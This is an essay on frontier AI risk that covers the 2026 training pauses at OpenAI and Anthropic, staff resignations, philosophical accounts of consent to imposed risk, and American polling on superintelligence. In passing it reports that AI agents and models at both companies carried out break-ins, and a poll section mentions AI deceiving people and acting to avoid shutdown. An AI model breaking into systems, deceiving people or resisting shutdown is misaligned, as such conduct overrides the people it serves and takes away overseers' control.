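Anthropic did not immediately follow OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic later moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Anthropic was responding to break-ins by its own models, so these steps aren't good evidence that one company's restraint makes another more careful.

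Competitors made no clear commercial gains after the pauses. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn, but its customers never lost access to its products, and the disappointing reception of a later model is a more direct explanation. Anthropic's sales were already growing very fast before July. Any technical gains by competitors are harder to measure because companies keep their best models private. The September pause lasted less than two weeks, so even a rival working at full speed could not have gained much.

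### What insiders say

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026), published between the two pauses, that no laboratory has solved safety well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He promises that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

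Yet Pachocki also believes that OpenAI can stay at the frontier only by working toward AI that improves itself, even though he does not think that greatly accelerating this research is the right choice for researchers as a group. He helps decide how fast OpenAI moves, so this is close to a first-hand description of the race in the economic models. His best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, however, is that defenders will need them to protect computer systems and to stop dangerous AI built by others.

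Two days after the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger. He believed that the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that an AI far smarter than people reliably does what people intend. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed.

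Doubts have spread beyond those who left. In November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but the July break-in began with models that OpenAI was testing internally. A company could also keep using an unreleased model to build the next one, so withholding models might slow its products without slowing its research.

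Insiders have seen systems and decisions that outsiders cannot, and expressing concern by resigning from a well-paid job is a greater sacrifice than signing a statement. However, the people who resign are likely to be among the most worried, and satisfied colleagues have little reason to speak publicly. Those who stay usually have a financial interest in the company, which makes Pachocki's and Hubinger's warnings more striking. Their testimony is strong evidence that people at both companies feel pressure to race and doubt that safety is keeping up, but it doesn't show how much slower either company would go without competitors.

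### Competition, learning or convenience

A company may weaken a safety promise because its competitors would take advantage of it, because the company has learned that the promise was badly designed, or because keeping it would be inconvenient. Anthropic's 2026 text contains evidence for all three reasons.

Anthropic still promises to wait when its competitors are no threat or are equally careful. This is the best textual evidence for the charge that competition was the main reason it changed its promise to delay, since that motive would give it no reason to drop the promise in those cases. The ambiguous tests are also a real lesson, but they would only justify better tests or wider safety margins. They don't explain why the promise now depends on what other companies do.

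The timing of the rewrite makes it harder to rule out that Anthropic changed its policy for convenience. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to be sure its newest model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. Passing that threshold would have required a written safety case but not a pause. The levels above it, which were still undefined, might have required a pause, and Anthropic acknowledges that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching them. A company that sincerely expected to be unable to keep a promise would do the same, and admitting this early is better than breaking the promise later.

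Companies' responses to common rules offer another clue, since a firm worried only about its rivals should accept a rule that also binds them. OpenAI says it supports international ways to decide when development should slow or stop, even if its own models improve more slowly as a result. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, Axios reports. Competition among American companies alone doesn't easily explain opposition to audits that competitors would also face, although a company can reasonably object to the details of a state law or prefer a national one. Fear of China might explain it better, and the Trump administration shares that fear. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September.

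Anthropic's remaining promises to delay may soon matter, since it told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach its threshold for highly capable models. OpenAI also has models far stronger than the ones it sells, so Anthropic may not have a clear lead. And if Pachocki is right that no laboratory has solved safety, Anthropic can hardly have strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk. Without a clear lead or such evidence, neither promise would apply, and any pause would depend on its leaders' decision at the time.

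OpenAI's pauses are limited evidence of whether a company could afford a longer one. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout and launched a new one between the pauses, so customers had little reason to leave. A year without a new model would be much harder to sustain, especially if competitors released better ones and OpenAI still had to raise money to cover its losses.

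## What consent to an imposed risk could mean

When a pause depends on a few executives, so does the risk that everyone else bears. The second charge against the developers is that the people bearing this risk never agreed to it. If agreement requires asking each person, the charge is plainly true, but nobody asks each person before building an airport either. Philosophers have described several looser kinds of consent, and one account of wrongful risk in which consent is not the main issue.

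### Informed consent and the veto

In medicine, informed consent is agreement by a person who understands the risk and is free to refuse it. A surgeon explains what could go wrong, and the patient can say no even if every doctor in the hospital recommends the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes this as a single non-expert having a veto over the experts.

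Informed consent works in medicine because a refusal mostly affects the patient who refuses. Someone who vetoes a dam or an AI model also decides for everyone who wanted it. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that the medical idea does not suit decisions about whole groups. No project that affects many people can go ahead if each of them has a veto. Hansson thinks "informed consent" is the wrong name for an arrangement without vetoes, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

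Under the medical standard of consent, an AI project would need agreement from everyone it put at risk. Even if only one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and the project would have to stop. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that the same rule would have stopped much of the technology that made people richer. No developer could meet this standard, so saying that one fails to meet it is a weak criticism.

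Informing people is also harder outside medicine. Asveld (2006) observes that the medical profession supplies the knowledge that defines health, whereas engineers rely on other fields to define safety and serve goals they set with clients and regulators. A patient can learn most of what matters from a doctor, but someone deciding about frontier AI would need to hear from computer scientists, biologists and economists, who disagree about how large the main danger is.

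### Collective consent

Collective consent is agreement given on behalf of a whole population through a legitimate procedure, such as an election, a referendum or a legislature's vote. It gives each person a share in the decision instead of a veto. People on the losing side did not agree to the risk, but they had a fair chance to prevent it.

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, thinks AI companies need this kind of consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it, and he wrote in August 2025 that "we have none of this". He thinks companies would need consent even if AI never caused a catastrophe, because successful AI would still transform work and the rest of society.

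Democracies can reasonably bind a minority to a decision partly because the minority may win a later vote and reverse it. Nobody could reverse a decision that led to human extinction. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority for a project that might cause extinction, and to seek consent again as the models change, since a legislature that approves one generation of AI has not approved a far more capable one.

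The larger difficulty is who votes. In a 2026 essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population", but no institution can hold such a vote. Americans, who elect the government with the most power over the leading developers, are about 4% of the world's population.

### Tacit consent

Perhaps people accept AI's risks by using its products. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) discusses a criterion proposed by Hansson that draws on this idea. Under this criterion, a risk to a person is acceptable if three conditions hold. The risk must belong to a social practice that seeks justice and works to her advantage. She must accept the practice by using its advantages. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits.

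Driving fits this fairly well. A driver endangers other people and accepts danger from them, gets to travel in return, and can vote for the politicians who set speed limits. Chatbot use fits badly, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter may never have heard that its maker fears a catastrophe. Even if she has, giving up the chatbot would not make her safer from a catastrophe. Her continued use therefore shows only that she finds it useful, which is some evidence against the claim that the public wants nothing to do with AI.

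### Hypothetical consent

A defender of the companies could also argue that people would have reason to agree to the risk if asked. This is hypothetical consent, and contractualism is its most developed form. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) explains the version developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject.

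Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. However many viewers there are, none of them has a complaint as serious as his, so the station must interrupt the match.

Comparing complaints is harder when nobody knows who will suffer. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects at the time of the decision, while ex post contractualists look at how people will end up. Steuwer uses an example from the philosopher Michael Otsuka on which the two groups disagree. A comet is about to cause a disaster, and the government can avert it in two ways. If it chooses the first, Bob, who lives in Florida, will certainly lose a leg. The second places 40 million Californians under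 a giant roulette wheel in the sky, which will drop a ball and kill exactly one of them at random.

On the ex ante view, spinning the wheel gives each Californian a 1 in 40 million chance of death, a risk people often take when they cross a road. Bob is certain to lose a leg if the government doesn't spin it, so he has the strongest complaint and the government may spin the wheel. On the ex post view, some Californian will certainly die if the government spins the wheel, and that person's complaint is stronger than Bob's. Otsuka would spare the Californian, while Steuwer's version of the ex ante view permits spinning the wheel.

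The same disagreement would arise over a limited AI disaster. Suppose releasing a model will lead to an attack that kills 8,000 people at random out of 8 billion. Each person's risk is one in a million, and an ex ante contractualist could allow the release if everyone's expected benefit from the model outweighs that risk. An ex post contractualist would have to justify the release to the 8,000 who are killed. The choice of view matters much less for extinction. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, each person's chance of dying from it is also 10%, however large the population is.

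Ex ante contractualism also protects people who can expect to lose. Morgan-Knapp suspects that gas drilling near his home would endanger his health and earn him nothing, so he could reasonably reject it even if it benefited the country overall. A worker who expects AI to take her job and give her little in return could reject a frontier project on the same ground. But almost every industry makes somebody worse off, and Morgan-Knapp admits that letting each loser block each project would ban far too much. Judging a whole system of rules instead would allow more projects, because someone who loses from one may gain from others.

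Compensation might let some people gain from a risk that would otherwise leave them worse off. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* objects that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims should be paid for the harm they suffer, and not only for the risk they ran. After human extinction, nobody would be left to receive either payment.

Hypothetical consent is most convincing when nobody can ask the person affected, as with an unconscious patient who needs surgery. A surgeon who operates on a conscious adult without asking does wrong, however good the reasons for the operation. Developers and governments cannot ask everyone about AI, but they could ask many people, which makes it harder to justify relying on what people would have said.

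### Unchecked power

In December 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at the self-driving taxis that Google was testing on their streets, slashed their tires and waved guns at them. One of the cars had nearly hit a 10-year-old boy. His mother complained that "they didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test".

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) use this case to explain how a company can wrong people it never injures. The boy was unhurt, so the danger to him was what philosophers call a pure risk, one that never turns into harm. Maheshwari and Nyholm believe the wrong lay in the company's power over the residents. They call this power domination, a term from republican political theory, and draw mainly on the philosopher Philip Pettit.

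Pettit's standard example is an enslaved person with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the enslaved person is unfree because the master could interfere at any moment. Power is dominating when its holder can use it at will and with impunity, and the people under it cannot control it. Self-driving car companies moved their tests to Arizona from states such as California to avoid stricter safety rules. The law did not require anyone to consult Arizona residents, who could not easily avoid their own streets, so their safety depended on decisions the companies made without them.

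This account can apply to AI even if the chance of catastrophe is small or no catastrophe ever comes. It can also apply when developers restrain themselves voluntarily. OpenAI chose to pause its training in 2026 and chose when to resume, and Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause without needing outside permission. A careful developer with that freedom resembles the kind master. People are safer with a kind master than with a cruel one, but they still depend on the master's goodwill.

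The remedy is an effective check on the power, which does not have to be a veto for everyone. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest letting people take part in decisions about the risks they face, contest those decisions, and hold the companies accountable. This partly solves Hansson's problem, because a project can go ahead despite some people's objections if they had a real opportunity to influence it.

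The philosopher Émile Torres calls the companies' conduct "a form of tyranny" in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026). Torres recalls that Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board, which OpenAI has not created. Torres also argues that companies that respected democracy would stop making AI more capable, since surveys show that the public dislikes it. That goes too far, because someone can be tired of chatbots and still want research on new medicines to continue.

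"Tyranny" also overstates the companies' freedom, because California has sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in and legislators can restrict what developers do. Maheshwari and Nyholm's point that domination comes in degrees fits better. A court that acts after an accident is a weaker check than a regulator that can refuse permission beforehand, and people in other countries may have no access to either.

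One objection to the domination account is that it covers too much. Someone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at a slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this gives us some reason not to play frisbee there, but the benefits easily outweigh it. The reply is sensible, but it means that an activity can involve domination without being wrong. We still have to weigh the risks of AI against its benefits, which the companies' defenders think are enormous.

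### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström begins his case against the developers with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. The passengers know the probability of disaster on their trip, but nobody knows the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. The possible benefit and the possible loss are both vastly larger for AI. The driver also asks the passengers for their consent, while Altman does not ask the people he puts at risk. Häggström thinks that each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

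He is right that permission is missing, and probably right that the odds are unknown. The difference in scale is less clear, because the benefits grow along with the dangers. A model that helped to cure cancer would offer much more than the trivial gain of five minutes. The comparison is strongest for a single product release, which might bring only slightly better software.

The taxi example also leaves open how small a risk must be to be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continuing to develop AI, and gave his own as 2%. He reasoned that humanity faces many other dangers and that AI might save us from some of them. Aaronson has separately estimated the probability that AI will destroy humanity, also at 2%. In *On being wrong about AI* he explains, half joking, that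 he got this estimate by taking the geometric mean of the 50% his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends might.

Other fields accept far less risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests using the accident risk in commercial aviation as a crude upper limit for a technology that could threaten the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. Aaronson's 2% is 200,000 times as high. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a model kills everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, although Häggström is wary of deciding such questions by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

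Häggström's most useful warning is against applying a risk limit to each release separately. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take the same risk with GPT-6, and so may the makers of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity survives *n* releases with probability 0.98^*n*.

| Releases | Chance that humanity survives them all |
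|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 34 | 50.3% |
| 35 | 49.3% |
| 50 | 36% |

If each release carried a separate 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,700.

Real releases are not independent. If the danger depends on one shared fact, such as whether current training methods produce models with hidden goals, several harmless releases are some evidence that the next similar one will be harmless. In that case, the total risk grows more slowly than in the table. But new models are more capable than old ones, so the risk per release could rise. Either way, a limit on the total risk has to cover the whole industry, because no single company can keep the total down by limiting only its own share.

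Häggström does not give his own Faust parameter, but he puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages and says his limit is far below that. He would require developers to prove that the risk is small before they release a model, so his case does not depend on everyone accepting his estimate. It does depend on having a way to prove that the risk is small, which he argues today's safety tests do not provide.

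### Everyday risks without consent

The companies' defenders can reply that everyone imposes risks on other people without asking. Morgan-Knapp's example is driving to a café for coffee, which carries a tiny chance of a fatal crash. If every victim's objection counted in full, nobody would be free to do anything.

The driving example shows that a lack of agreement does not by itself make imposing a risk wrong, so "nobody asked us" is an incomplete argument. It does not show that the risk from frontier AI is comparable to the risk from driving. Drivers expose one another to similar dangers, share the benefits, and need licenses. A few companies impose the risk from frontier AI on billions of people who do not expose them to any comparable danger. Some insiders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, such as Hubinger's of more than 10%, are also far higher than the risk from driving to a café.

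### The lives that delay would cost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) criticizes the comparison with Russian roulette that Russell and others use. A healthy person who refuses to play roulette goes on living, but about 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the patient will die of the disease.

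His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, it cures aging, and people die only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives them about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a chance *x* of disaster, launching it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

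Bostrom also models delay, since few people want to choose between launching now and never launching. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people continue to die in the meantime. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Safety work would achieve the most during that pause, because researchers would have the finished system to work on. Longer delays are better if the initial danger is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate.

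These models overstate the harm of short delays. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years to live. But the actual rate is about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year), because most people are not yet old. Even if superintelligence could prevent all those deaths from its first day, a year's delay that cut the chance of extinction by 0.8 percentage points would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. At the levels of danger that insiders describe, a year of good safety work might well reduce the risk by that much.

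Bostrom's reply shows that delay also has victims and that a fair account must count them, but it does not show that anyone has agreed to the risk. Häggström complains in his 2026 response that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Bostrom set out to calculate what would benefit people now alive, which is a legitimate question, and he says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. But the surgery comparison is least convincing on consent, where the objection is strongest, because heart patients choose for themselves whether to have surgery.

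Unlike a single patient, humanity also includes people with different interests in when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want it soon, while those who are young and comfortable lose less by waiting. An 80-year-old and a 20-year-old could both be rational and give opposite answers. We cannot decide whose answer should prevail by calculating the average benefit.

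### How much risk people might accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of AI against higher income. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Society decides how many years to keep using it.

Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. One more year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of life worth 6% of consumption (1% × 6) and a gain of 10%, so they should continue. As people grow richer, extra money matters less to them and a year of life is worth more in comparison. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

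How soon they reach that point depends on their risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption stops improving their lives:

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If AI is twice as dangerous, with a 2% chance of extinction each year, the expected loss is 12% from the start. This is more than the 10% gain, so even the people with the lowest risk aversion in the table should stop immediately. Jones stresses that he made up the annual risks to illustrate the trade-off. In later slides, Jones (2025) finds a similar drop for a single gamble, from 33% to about 2%.

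Even cautious people could accept large risks again if AI also let them live much longer, because they would be risking years of life to gain more of them. This is why Bostrom's limits are so much higher than most of those in the table. Both results therefore depend heavily on whether AI would cure aging, which is still uncertain.

Jones and Bostrom show that accepting some risk of extinction can be rational, so a critic cannot assume that everyone would refuse. This argument relies on hypothetical consent, and it applies only to people whose preferences would lead them to accept the risk. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and may accept gambles that rich people would reject. For someone with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 who doubts that AI will lengthen lives, Hubinger's estimate is well above the acceptable level of risk.

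### People with no say

Every practical way of obtaining consent misses some of the people at risk. A farmer in Kenya cannot vote in an American election but would die in the same catastrophe as American voters. Foreign governments could consent for their citizens by treaty, but some governments do not represent their own people, and few have much influence over a company in California.

Children cannot vote or give informed consent, although they have the most years to lose and perhaps the most to gain. In medicine, a parent decides for them. Maheshwari and Nyholm acknowledge that the domination account is not much help here, because Pettit designed his theory for relations between adults. They suggest that putting a child at risk may be wrong for a different reason, such as a failure of care.

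If humanity dies out, future people will never exist, so under a theory based on individual complaints it is hard to identify anyone who could complain. Yet many people would count the loss of all later generations as part of what makes extinction so bad. Bostrom leaves these generations out of his 2026 calculation and says he will analyze them separately. Häggström cares about them but no longer bases his argument on them, because he thinks the danger to people alive today is reason enough.

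Hypothetical consent can include all these groups because it doesn't require asking anyone. Someone else has to guess what they would say, though, and a developer with a product to sell is a poor choice for that job. An independent representative would be better, such as the attorneys general who spoke for the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity, but only if the representative's duties cover the risk itself.

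### Four tests for real procedures

No AI developer could obtain informed consent from everyone, so it would be pointless to judge real procedures by that standard alone. Four questions are more useful:

- Information: did people understand the risk, including how much the experts disagree about it?
- Freedom to refuse: was "no" a real option, for each person or for the group, without a heavy penalty?
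- Inclusion: did the people who would bear the risk take part, or did someone have a duty to represent them?
- Effect on the decision: did the people with power over the project have to act on the answer?

The questions about information and refusal come from medical consent. The question of who is included matters most for collective consent. The question of whether the public's answer affects the decision matters most for the domination account, because a company that can ignore that answer still has unchecked power.

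A procedure can do well on one test and badly on another. An opinion poll may represent a whole country without binding anyone, while a citizens' assembly may inform its members thoroughly but include only a hundred people. A referendum in one town can block a building without giving the next town any say. Just as a well-informed patient can agree to a foolish operation, a procedure that passed all four tests could still approve a reckless project.

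## Opinion polls and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 more than 1,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes public agreement a condition for building AI far more capable than any human. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, also released an opinion poll on the subject, and other pollsters asked similar questions throughout 2026. Polls are the cheapest way to find out what a country's public thinks about a risk, so they are a natural first check on the claim that the public never agreed to this one.

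### What the signatories asked for

The signatories want governments to prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". Neither scientific consensus nor public support would be enough on its own to lift the prohibition.

The first signatories included Hinton, Russell and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and several religious leaders. The count later reached 71,390, including 5,000 signatures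 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The list shows that concern about superintelligence crosses political lines, but not how common that concern is, because people who disagree don't sign.

In 2023 the same institute asked laboratories to stop training their strongest models for at least six months. The new request is narrower. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, points out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that companies could go on building ordinary AI. He adds that many of the loudest critics don't expect superintelligence for years and that, if they are right, the prohibition would hardly affect them yet. His argument has weakened since 2025, because Anthropic has now told investors it may soon have models that dramatically speed up AI progress.

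### What they left undefined

The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement by Hardin, has a looser definition that requires only "most" cognitive tasks, so a system could meet it well before meeting the preamble's. A prohibition would also have to apply before the system exists, when its developer may not know how capable it will be.

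"Strong public buy-in" is even vaguer. The statement does not specify whether a poll, a referendum or a treaty would establish it, how large a majority it requires, or whether the public could later withdraw it. It also does not specify whose buy-in is needed, and Americans could agree while most of the world refused.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought this vagueness hid what a prohibition would require. As Mowshowitz recounts the exchange, Ball argued that stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organization with essentially unchecked power, and that few people would happily sign a statement asking for that. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, agreed. Ball objected most to the promise to lift the prohibition once superintelligence is safe, because he could not see how anyone would do the research needed to meet that condition.

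Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that a child labor law is far easier to carry out. Both have a point. A demand can come before the details, but until the details exist, two people could sign the same sentence with very different laws in mind, and nobody can compare the drawbacks of the prohibition with the danger it would prevent.

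One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Probably few had before people started using them, but people could try cars and telephones a few at a time and change the rules when something went wrong, which isn't possible after an extinction. Russell relies on this difference in the announcement when he defends the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures.

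A more practical objection is that the delay would lead to more deaths and cost money. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, responded that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families, and that an American ban would give China an advantage without removing the danger.

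### What Americans tell pollsters

The poll released with the statement asked 2,000 American adults how companies should develop "superhuman AI". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which gives the full results, classes 64% of adults as "not bought in", 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in". Transformer splits the "not bought in" group into the 30% of adults who thought nobody should ever develop such AI and the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.

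Tegmark summarized the poll as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", and he seems to have subtracted that figure from 100. But the "bought in" group also includes people who would leave development to normal business processes, about 11% of adults. Tegmark's 95% includes them and the ambiguous and undecided as well as opponents, so the 64% is a fairer measure of opposition.

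The institute campaigns on AI, and so does the AI Policy Institute, which the research group AI Impacts describes as a "pro-caution advocacy organization". It helps to compare their results with those of pollsters who don't campaign on AI. Two such pollsters questioned Americans in the same week of September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers safety standards and the pace of development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The fourth poll in the table comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

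| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | September 29 to October 5, 2025; 2,000 adults | How companies should develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only once confirmed safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% in favor |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 24–27, 2026; 1,202 adults | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support; 9% oppose |
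| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same survey | What American AI companies should do about the pace | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety; 47% slow down |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the United States is developing too quickly | 64% too quickly; about a quarter at the right pace; 8% too slowly |

A Wall Street Journal poll had similar results. According to Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, 57% of Americans favor immediate federal regulation, and 63% favor a pause in AI development and data center construction so that safeguards can be put in place. Austin doesn't include the poll questions. If one question covered both AI development and data center construction, some people could have said yes mainly because they didn't want a noisy data center nearby.

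Independent pollsters and advocates both found majorities for caution, so the result is not a product of how the advocates asked their questions. Majorities in both parties share this view. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

Most of these majorities want slower AI development or stricter rules, and far fewer people want development to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarizes a September 2026 poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Even in the institute's own poll, more people would allow superhuman AI on some terms than would never allow it.

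Concern about AI varies between countries, which is a good reason not to treat American opinion as the world's. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. The median share who were mainly concerned was 34%, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Pew asked about everyday use, not catastrophe, so the answers don't show whether South Koreans would accept a risk of extinction.

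### How wording changes the answers

The published margins of error, usually about three percentage points, cover only random variation in who is sampled. Fox News warns in its AI poll that question wording and order can also influence results.

Quinnipiac's September survey asked the same people about both safety and competition with China. It found that 86% favored slowing down for the sake of safety standards and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Because the two percentages add up to 155, at least 55% of respondents must have said yes to both. Campaigners for strict rules and campaigners for speed could therefore claim the same majority. The article notes that the answers don't show which goal people would give up if they had to choose.

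The share of people who call competition with China important depends on how pollsters ask. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC survey called competing with China "extremely" or "very" important. Quinnipiac's figure, from within days of that survey, was about 20 points higher. The most likely explanation is that Quinnipiac's total includes people who answered "somewhat" important, as its total for guardrails does. Quinnipiac's phrase "staying ahead" may also sound more attractive than AP-NORC's "competing".

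Bryson Gillette asked about benefits and dangers separately. For "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals, 83% of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it and 61% thought mass unemployment was a good reason not to, so at least 44% accepted both reasons. For superhuman AI, only 58% thought "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to develop it. The two questions differed in both the technology and the promised benefit, so we can't tell how much of the 25-point drop comes from each. Support for AI medicine may look stronger in polls that ask only about curing diseases than in polls that also mention ending death.

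Small changes in wording can affect poll results even when the subject isn't emotive. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause on AI research, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov polls, and suggested that its more neutral wording explained the gap.

Questions about data centers produce a much larger gap. In March 2026, 65% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed one in their community, and by September 72% did. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that between those dates the consulting firm Milltown found only 34% opposed to one near their home and 38% in favor. Opposition is unlikely to have halved and then doubled within six months. More than a quarter of Milltown's respondents took neither side, which suggests that many people have no firm view and take a side only when a pollster presses them.

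The most useful questions make people choose between two things they want. Quinnipiac's phrase about slowing development does this to some extent, but the downside it mentions is abstract. A respondent who accepts slower development might answer differently if the question mentioned a cancer drug arriving three years later or a Chinese company reaching superintelligence first.

### What respondents know, and how much they care

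Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 things AI might or might not be able to do. About 24% answered at least 12 correctly, 61% answered 8 to 11, and 15% answered fewer. Most knew that AI can recommend films and can't feel genuine emotions. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down.

Among people with high scores, 72% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of people with low scores. This counts against the idea that people fear AI only because they don't understand it. But the result is partly built into the test, since someone who already believes that AI deceives people and resists shutdown gets two more answers right and also has more reason to worry. The pattern reversed when respondents rated their own knowledge, with self-described experts among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development,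 at 46%.

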